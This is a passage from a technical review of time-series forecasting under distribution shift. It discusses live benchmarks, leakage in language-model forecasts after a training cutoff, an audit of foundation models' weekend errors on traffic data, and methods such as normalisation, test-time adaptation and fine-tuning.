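| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 | 1.1% | 0.010 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.00 | 10.00 | 1.5% | 0.100 |

The three leaders on the static benchmarks also lead on the live data when ranked by RMSE, which scores a single predicted value. The reversal appears only in CRPS, and some of those scores are hard to believe. Chronos-2's bitcoin forecasts were off by about 1%, much like Moirai's, yet its CRPS was 14 times as high. For most models in the table, the CRPS is close to the percentage error written as a fraction, which suggests that it is measured relative to the price. On that scale, a CRPS of 0.112 with such a small error would mean that Chronos-2's forecasts for the next 24 hours had a standard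 deviation of about half the price, which seems very unlikely for a leading model.

A more likely explanation is that the benchmark did not score all the models in the same way or on the same days. It scores a model only on outcomes that arrive after the model joins, so models that joined at different times can be scored on different weeks. On temperatures at San Francisco airport, the day-to-day variation in squared error was between 25 and 28 for Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM and all four classical methods, but below 4 for the other five models. Methods as different as Chronos-2 and the seasonal naive forecast are unlikely to have such similar variation unless both were scored on a few days with very large errors that were not included for the other five models.

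Two further results count against a real reversal. In four weekly CRPS rankings from July, the lead alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM and TabPFN-TS. TimesFM also had the best CRPS in Impermanent, although it was the worst of the eight foundation models here. Wen and colleagues could settle whether the reversal is real by ranking all twelve methods on only the forecasts that every method made.

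### Nobody chooses the shift in a live test

Recording forecasts in advance prevents both kinds of leakage, but a live test can then cover only the shifts that happen to occur while it runs. The Shifts benchmark deliberately tests models on data from Tel Aviv and from snowy conditions, whereas a live test run in a quiet month contains little shift. If a certain kind of shock occurs once every ten years on average, a one-year live test has about a 10% chance of including it, and a one-month test has less than a 1% chance.

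A live test can be misleading if it covers only a quiet period. On New York traffic speeds, a test that ended in 2019 would have ranked Graph WaveNet above the simple LSTM, but the LSTM did much better during the pandemic.

Slow changes are easier for a live test to include, but the models also receive recent data with every forecast. In Impermanent's daily rounds, a repository that became popular in the autumn has months of high counts in its history by January. A good score then shows that a model can use recent history, which is valuable in practice, but not that the model would have anticipated the change.

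A live test also has no matched in-distribution score, which is needed to calculate degradation. But both benchmarks run a simple method alongside the models, which gives a rough idea of whether a month was unusually hard to forecast.

Waiting for the outcomes can also take years. One LiveHouse-TS dataset covers China's annual economic output with a five-year forecast horizon, so nobody can fully score a forecast made in 2026 until 2030 at the earliest.

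Benchmarks could ease some of these limits by keeping every forecast. Researchers could later compare the models on only the days when a series changed abruptly, as others have done with record-breaking weather. They would still need a held-out test for a particular shift that has not yet occurred in the live data.

### Language models after their training cutoff

General-purpose language models can also forecast, and for them leakage can come from text as well as numbers. A model trained on news up to 2024 may have learned which film was a hit in 2023, so it could forecast searches for that film without having trained on the search data.

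Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, tested whether models had seen the test data using TimesX, a benchmark of 190 series with matching text, such as holiday dates and descriptions of news events. On 120 weekly series of Google search interest, they compared two language models' errors before and after June 2024, the models' published training cutoff. As a control, they ran two time-series foundation models whose documented training data rule out leakage in either period. Three of the team had also worked on one of these, TimesFM. The scores are MASE, and the increases are calculated from them.

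| Model | Type | Before June 2024 | After June 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Language model | 0.514 | 0.594 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 0.606 | 0.681 | 12% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Time-series model | 0.563 | 0.573 | 2% |
| Moirai-2.0 | Time-series model | 0.691 | 0.696 | 1% |

The later period was barely harder for the time-series models, so difficulty probably explains little of the language models' decline in accuracy. The model with the lowest error also changed, from Gemini before the June 2024 cutoff to TimesFM after it. DeepSeek's lead over Moirai shrank from 12% to 2%.

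Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to contamination, but part of it could be a real loss of skill. A language model trained on data up to June 2024 has no information about products and public figures that appeared later, which makes searches for them harder to forecast. Leakage should make the error jump at the cutoff, while outdated training data should make it grow gradually over the following months. Monthly scores could distinguish between these patterns, which look the same in an average for each period.

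Even when a series falls after the cutoff, the text supplied with it can also leak the outcome if an article about an event was written or updated later. TimesX therefore uses one language model to propose relevant events, a second to check them against web pages, and a third to add details from searches limited by date. The process costs about $0.70 per series for each three-month period, or roughly $130 for all 190 series, so the test is affordable to renew as new models appear.

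These results concern search interest, which often follows the news, not forecasts of the news itself. ForecastBench (2025), which Garza and colleagues cite as the closest precedent for their benchmark, tests language models on single future events. Such questions allow the same comparison before and after a cutoff, but they need a different control because a time-series model cannot answer questions such as whether a government will fall. Human forecasters could serve as the control if they answered the same questions before the outcomes were known.

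## Does a larger shift do more harm, and can the harm be repaired?

A road authority can compare this month's traffic with last year's without waiting for a forecast to fail. If bigger differences in the data reliably led to bigger errors, the authority could use this comparison to decide when to retrain its model, and benchmark designers could use it to choose which conditions to hold out.

### Measuring the size of a shift

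A common measure of the difference between two sets of readings is the Wasserstein-1 distance. For sets of equal size, you sort each set, pair the values in order and average the gaps. Here is an invented example with three readings per set, in vehicles per 15 minutes:

$$\text{weekday: } 20,\ 40,\ 90 \qquad \text{weekend: } 10,\ 30,\ 50$$
$$W_1=\frac{|20-10|+|40-30|+|90-50|}{3}=20.$$

For two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ in general, the formula uses their quantile functions, which give the value below which a share $u$ of the readings lies:

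$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\int_0^1\big|F_\mu^{-1}(u)-F_\nu^{-1}(u)\big|\,du.$$

The distance does not depend on when the readings occurred. If the morning rush moved to midday and the readings otherwise stayed the same, the distance would be zero, but a model that still predicted a morning rush could be badly wrong.

### Nine shifts in three traffic datasets

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested whether this distance predicts where the foundation models Chronos-2 and TimesFM do badly. They used both models without further training on three traffic datasets. METR-LA (Los Angeles) and PEMS-BAY (San Francisco Bay Area) record speeds every five minutes, at 207 and 325 sensors respectively. The San Diego part of LargeST records vehicle counts every 15 minutes. The models received the last 512 readings from each sensor and forecast the next 12, which cover one hour for speeds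 and three hours for counts.

In each dataset, the team compared weekdays with weekends, rush hours with the rest of the day, and most of the sensors with a group held out from one area. The table gives the distance and the change in MAE for each comparison. A negative change means the error was lower in the second condition.

| Dataset | Second condition | Distance | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
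| Los Angeles | Weekends | 4.3 mph | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| Los Angeles | Off-peak hours | 6.8 mph | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| Los Angeles | Other sensors | 5.5 mph | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area | Weekends | 4.2 mph | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| Bay Area | Off-peak hours | 7.4 mph | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| Bay Area | Other sensors | 3.5 mph | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego | Weekends | 55.1 vehicles | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| San Diego | Off-peak hours | 142.2 vehicles | −33.7% | −35.2% |
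| San Diego | Other sensors | 92.6 vehicles | −26.1% | −25.7% |

In seven of the nine comparisons, neither model's error rose. Off-peak hours had the largest distance in every dataset, yet both models did much better in those hours than in rush hour. Of the three San Diego comparisons, weekends had the smallest distance but were the only one in which the error rose.

Some of these results are less certain than others. When Bishi and colleagues resampled whole days, the 95% interval for the San Diego weekend rise in error was 13% to 45% for Chronos-2 but −2% to 20% for TimesFM, so the rise is clear only for Chronos-2. Grouping the San Diego sensors differently turned the improvement on held-out sensors into a decline, which would bring the number of harmless shifts to six out of nine. The results also depend on the error measure. In off-peak hours, when there are few vehicles to count, Chronos-2's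 percentage error in San Diego rose by 63% although its MAE fell.

To combine the datasets, the team divided each distance by the largest distance in its dataset and averaged the two models' changes in error. The rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.47 ($p=0.20$). Two other measures of shift size did no better, with correlations of −0.41 for the difference in means and −0.25 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

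The correlation is negative mostly because off-peak traffic is easy to forecast. Without the three off-peak comparisons, the figures in the table give a correlation of +0.14. Bishi and colleagues adjusted for difficulty by measuring skill, the percentage by which a model's error is lower than that of a historical average. The correlation between distance and lost skill was +0.02.

This adjustment also shows that the two apparent failures differ. The held-out sensors in Los Angeles were harder for every model, including the historical average, and the foundation models lost less accuracy there than the historical average did. In San Diego, the historical average and the trained graph models had lower errors on weekends than over the whole test period, so weekends were not harder in general. Chronos-2, however, had about a third less error than the historical average on weekdays but 21% more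 on weekends, so weekday results would have been a poor basis for choosing a weekend model.

Nine comparisons are too few to show that distance and harm are unrelated. A rank correlation would need to be about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, and a rough 95% interval around +0.02 runs from −0.7 to +0.7. The audit is better evidence that a small distance does not make a condition safe.

The audit also does not strictly test distribution shift. Nobody held weekends or off-peak hours out of the foundation models' training, and the models' developers have not published the full training data. The distance between weekdays and weekends may therefore not reflect how far either is from the training data.

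### Why a large change of level can be harmless

Both foundation models standardise their input. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean $m(x)$ of the context $x$, divides by its standard deviation $s(x)$, passes the result through a network $g$ and then reverses the two steps:

$$f(x)=s(x)\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)}\right)+m(x).$$

Suppose every reading in the context rises by the same amount $b$. Then

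$$m(x+b)=m(x)+b,\qquad s(x+b)=s(x),$$
$$\frac{(x+b)-m(x+b)}{s(x+b)}=\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)},$$
$$f(x+b)=f(x)+b.$$

The network receives the same input as before, and the forecast rises by $b$. If the true future also rises by $b$, the error stays the same, but the Wasserstein-1 distance is $|b|$, which can be arbitrarily large.

A change of scale has a similar effect, because multiplying the context by a positive number $a$ multiplies the forecast by $a$. If traffic in a quiet period is half its usual level at every hour, the distance may be large, but the model's MAE halves and its percentage error stays the same.

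Bishi and colleagues checked the released models and found that doubling a real context exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to every reading changed its MAE by 0.78%, which they attribute to rounding. TimesFM standardises slightly differently, and its results matched the formula almost perfectly.

The proof explains how a large distance can be harmless, but it doesn't fully explain the audit's results. The team removed level and scale by recalculating the distance on standardised windows, and its correlation with harm across all 18 pairs of model and comparison was still negative, at −0.56. If the distance had failed only because it included level and scale, removing them should have made it more useful.

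### Why Saturdays went wrong

The proof requires the context and the future to change together, but on a Saturday they do not. In San Diego, 512 readings cover 128 hours, so at 8 a.m. on a Saturday the context goes back to the start of Monday and contains five working days but only eight hours of the weekend. A model that continues the weekday pattern will wrongly forecast a morning rush hour.

Forecasts recovered on Sundays, when the context includes the whole of Saturday. Chronos-2's error was 67% above its weekday level on Saturdays but only 2% above it on Sundays. TimesFM's error was 34% above its weekday level on Saturdays and 10% below it on Sundays. This is consistent with the Saturday errors being caused by the lack of a weekend day in the context, but Bishi and colleagues do not test this explanation directly. They tried shorter contexts, which did not solve the problem, but not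 one long enough to include the previous Saturday.

The speed datasets don't fit this explanation well, because their contexts cover less than two days, yet their weekend errors did not rise. Speeds may be easier to forecast because traffic on an uncongested road moves at about the speed limit on any day, and the models had to forecast only one hour ahead.

### A study that found a correlation

Across separate datasets, distance seems to be a better guide. Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, compared 30 datasets, including electricity use, web traffic and solar power. They scaled the values to between 0 and 1, cut the series into windows of equal length and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to each dataset's windows. They then calculated a related Wasserstein distance between the distributions, with means $\mu$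 and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$d^2=\lVert\mu_X-\mu_Y\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_X+\Sigma_Y-2\sqrt{\Sigma_X\Sigma_Y}\right).$$

Chen and colleagues trained two forecasters, Lag-Llama and PatchTST, from scratch on one dataset at a time and tested them on all 30. The correlation between distance and error was above 0.60 for models trained on a traffic or electricity dataset, but negative for Lag-Llama trained on hourly Uber trips. They suggest that the Uber data may not fit a normal distribution well.

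These results are compatible with the audit. Chen and colleagues trained each model on a single dataset, so their distance compares the model's training data with the test data, whereas the audit's distance compares two sets of test data. Their datasets also differ much more than weekdays and weekends on the same roads, which makes a relationship easier to detect. Finally, their distance uses the covariance, which includes how each reading relates to later ones, so it captures some of the time pattern that Wasserstein-1 on raw readings misses.

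The correlations above 0.60 may overstate how well distance predicts the harm a shift does. The 30 datasets include near-copies, such as two electricity datasets with almost the same average and spread, which are bound to be close together and transfer well. Some targets may also be hard for every model. The same problem applies to the embedding distance between driving datasets.

Researchers have not settled on one distance measure. *DISC* (2026) compares ten ways of measuring similarity, including some based on dynamic time warping, which stretches two series to line up their shapes, and examines whether the best choice depends on the model and the task. The audit suggests it would, because a distance is useful only if it measures differences that affect the forecaster.

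### Normalisation and its limit

Many proposed repairs start with the same standardising step, which reversible instance normalisation adds to forecasters that lack it. For example, if a sensor's recent readings average 400 vehicles with a standard deviation of 100, the network receives a reading of 500 as +1. If it outputs +0.5, the forecast is 450. If a new housing estate adds 200 vehicles to every reading, the average rises to 600 and the network receives 700 as +1. Its output is still +0.5, which now gives a forecast of 650 without retraining.

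Normalisation works when the future has about the same mean and spread as the context. If the housing estate fills up just after the context ends, the forecast will be 200 vehicles too low. Normalisation also cannot correct for concept shift, in which the relationship between the past and the future changes.

Bishi and colleagues tested this repair on Graph WaveNet, which normally uses one mean and standard deviation for the whole training set. They trained it on San Diego weekdays and tested it on weekends. Standardising each window separately reduced the gap between weekday and weekend error from 43% to 26%, but the weekend error rose from 24.67 to 27.85 vehicles. The gap narrowed because the weekday error rose more, from roughly 17 to 22 vehicles, as these figures imply.

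### Training for relationships that last

Another approach is to train a model on several environments, such as cities or seasons, and discourage it from relying on relationships that hold in only some of them. VREx, one of the methods tested in WOODS, minimises

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}R_e+\lambda\,\operatorname{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_E),$$

where $R_e$ is the average error in environment $e$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for unequal errors. A link between the school run and morning traffic, for instance, holds in term time but not in the holidays. A model that relied on it everywhere would have unequal errors and pay the penalty.

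*Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* gives two reasons why this is difficult for time series. First, the data seldom come with environment labels. Second, the method assumes that the inputs contain enough information to determine the outcome, but past readings often don't. For example, last week's data don't include next week's cold spell, which may cause a flu outbreak.

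The paper proposes a method, ShifTS, which is unrelated to the Shifts dataset. During training, ShifTS uses past and future values of outside variables such as temperature. It cuts them into overlapping windows, learns a weight for each window position based on how much it helps predict the target, and discards positions with below-average weights. It uses the weighted sum of the rest as a new input. Because future values are unknown when the model is in use, ShifTS also learns to predict this input from past data. It standardises the data first and reverses that step at the end.

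The paper reports consistent gains over other methods for several forecasters and datasets. However, the method treats a pattern as stable if it stays useful throughout the training period, and such a pattern may not stay useful in later years. For example, links between road sensors can improve forecasts throughout one year and worsen them in the next.

### Trying to predict the next model

Retraining a forecaster every month produces a series of past versions, which researchers have tried to use to build a model suited to the months ahead. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested several ways of doing this without future data. Their tasks were language modelling, news summarisation, labelling news articles and academic papers, classifying land use from satellite images, and predicting gender from old yearbook photos. None of the tasks used numerical time series.

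If $\theta_t$ stands for the latest model's parameters, the simplest option is to keep using $\theta_t$. The team compared this with averaging past versions, with shrinking the latest one to $\alpha\theta_t$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and with continuing the most recent change:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{\theta_t-\theta_{t-\Delta t}}{\Delta t}.$$

None of these consistently beat the latest model. Shrinking helped slightly on language modelling and summarisation but not on the other tasks. Continuing the recent change did worse than leaving the model alone. Even when the team used future data to choose $\alpha$ for summarisation, the best value was often below one or negative, so a step backwards would have worked better. The team also tried three kinds of invariance training on the labelling and image tasks, but none was consistently best.

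Madaan and colleagues argue that without assumptions about how the data change, the future can differ from the past in any way. Their models had 70 million to 770 million parameters, so the result does not come only from toy examples. The result may be too pessimistic for traffic or electricity, which have strong daily and yearly cycles. Forecasters also soon learn what happened, an advantage that this test ruled out.

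### Correcting forecasts as outcomes arrive

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use. In image recognition, the correct labels usually stay unknown, so the model has to adapt without them. In forecasting, the outcomes arrive by themselves. Most recent methods keep the forecaster frozen and train small correction modules on its latest errors. Jeon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DBCM*, describe the steps as

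$$x'=C_{\text{in}}(x),\qquad \hat y=f(x'),\qquad \hat y'=C_{\text{out}}(\hat y),$$

where $C_{\text{in}}$ corrects the input, $C_{\text{out}}$ corrects the forecast, and only these two modules change.

Earlier methods mostly learned a separate correction for each series in a dataset. Jeon and colleagues found that the errors in different series have much in common. Across six datasets, they could explain about 93% of the variation in the errors with only 30% as many shared patterns as there were series. Their method therefore learns one correction for all the series and a small extra correction for each. They report that it consistently beats earlier adaptation methods.

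These methods depend on when the outcomes arrive. At step 8, a model that forecasts the next four steps has complete outcomes only for forecasts it made at step 4 or earlier. In *TEFL*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) build this delay into training. A small network receives the errors of the latest forecast with complete outcomes and adds a correction to the new forecast. They report a 5% to 10% lower MAE on average, and up to 19.5% lower in difficult conditions.

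Some methods adapt before the whole outcome has arrived. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that adaptation methods differ in when and how they use outcomes. Jeon and colleagues score forecasts after adjustment, which can use outcomes that have arrived since the original forecast. They apply the same rule to every adaptation method, so the comparison between these methods is fair. But part of the methods' advantage over an unadapted forecaster may come from newer information.

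### What artificial shifts can test

Researchers often test adaptation by adding a shift to existing data. TTFBench, a synthetic benchmark that Jeon and colleagues use, adds trends, seasonal patterns, regime changes and noise to the test part only, so its designers know exactly what changed and when. They can also double a trend and leave everything else the same, which would directly test whether a larger shift does more harm and is rarely possible with natural data.

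*Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) adds three kinds of shift to hourly data from an electricity transformer. Updating only the model's normalisation settings worked best when the mean and variance drifted gradually. Sudden changes in structure were the hardest case, where the model did worse than a simple baseline from the training data even after adaptation.

However, the designers choose the shifts, and their choice can favour a particular method. A normalisation update is well suited to a drifting mean, so its success there is unsurprising. Adding a constant to the whole test series would be an even weaker test of Chronos-2. By the proof, its errors would stay the same apart from rounding, so a perfect result would not show how well it forecasts Saturdays.

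Artificial shifts also don't show how often each kind of shift occurs in practice, or in what combinations. Added noise has the further problem that it would raise even an ideal model's error, because nobody can forecast random noise. Failure on a simple artificial shift is good evidence that a method has a weakness, but a method that succeeds still needs testing on natural shifts that its designers did not choose.

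### What repaired the weekend forecasts

The San Diego weekends are one such natural test. Bishi and colleagues preregistered a prediction that an adapter would reduce the weekend rise in Chronos-2's error by at least 10%. The adapter made one small update for each context, using only the readings in that context. It lowered the model's loss (a score for its predicted distribution) by 13.1% on weekday validation data, but on weekends it raised the loss by 8.3% and the MAE from 26.14 to 27.80 vehicles.

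The table compares this with the team's other attempts. The last three rows use equally large training sets.

| Forecaster | Change | Weekend MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | None | 26.14 |
| Chronos-2 | Adapter | 27.80 |
| Chronos-2 | Context of 48 hours instead of 128 | 26.80 |
| TimesFM | None | 23.82 |
| TimesFM | Context of 48 hours instead of 128 | 23.11 |
| Historical average | None | 21.57 |
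| Graph WaveNet | Trained on all the weekday data | 24.67 |
| Graph WaveNet | Trained on some weekdays | 29.27 |
| Graph WaveNet | Trained on weekends only | 15.60 |
| Graph WaveNet | Trained on a mixture of all days | 15.35 |

The adapter's failure is evidence against this kind of adaptation, but not against methods that learn from outcomes, because the adapter never used any. A method that did use them could also forecast poorly on Saturday morning, because its latest corrections would come from Friday. With a three-hour horizon, it couldn't check a complete Saturday forecast until three hours after making it.

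Graph WaveNet's weekend error was almost twice as high when its training set contained no weekends as when an equally large set included them. This is the strongest evidence about the cause of the errors, since the amount of data cannot explain the difference. The same was true in the cyclone experiment.

Bishi and colleagues also tried using different forecasters for weekdays and weekends. On validation data, Chronos-2 did best on weekdays and the historical average did best on weekends. Switching between them gave a weekend error of 21.57 and an error of 20.46 over the whole test period, lower than either foundation model achieved alone. A Graph WaveNet trained on all days still did better, at 18.50. Switching works here because weekends are known in advance, so it would not help with an unannounced road closure.

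The team did not fine-tune Chronos-2 or TimesFM on San Diego data that included weekends, which would be the closest equivalent to retraining Graph WaveNet. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the target dataset generally reduced the error in their tests. Ordinary fine-tuning can also overfit a small dataset. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRFT*, try to avoid this with reinforcement learning. The model generates several forecasts for each example and is rewarded for accuracy and for matching the shape of the true series. They report better results than with ordinary fine-tuning, including under shifts over time. Both methods need data from where the model will be used. An authority can collect more weekends within a month, but a company entering a new city would first have to record its traffic.
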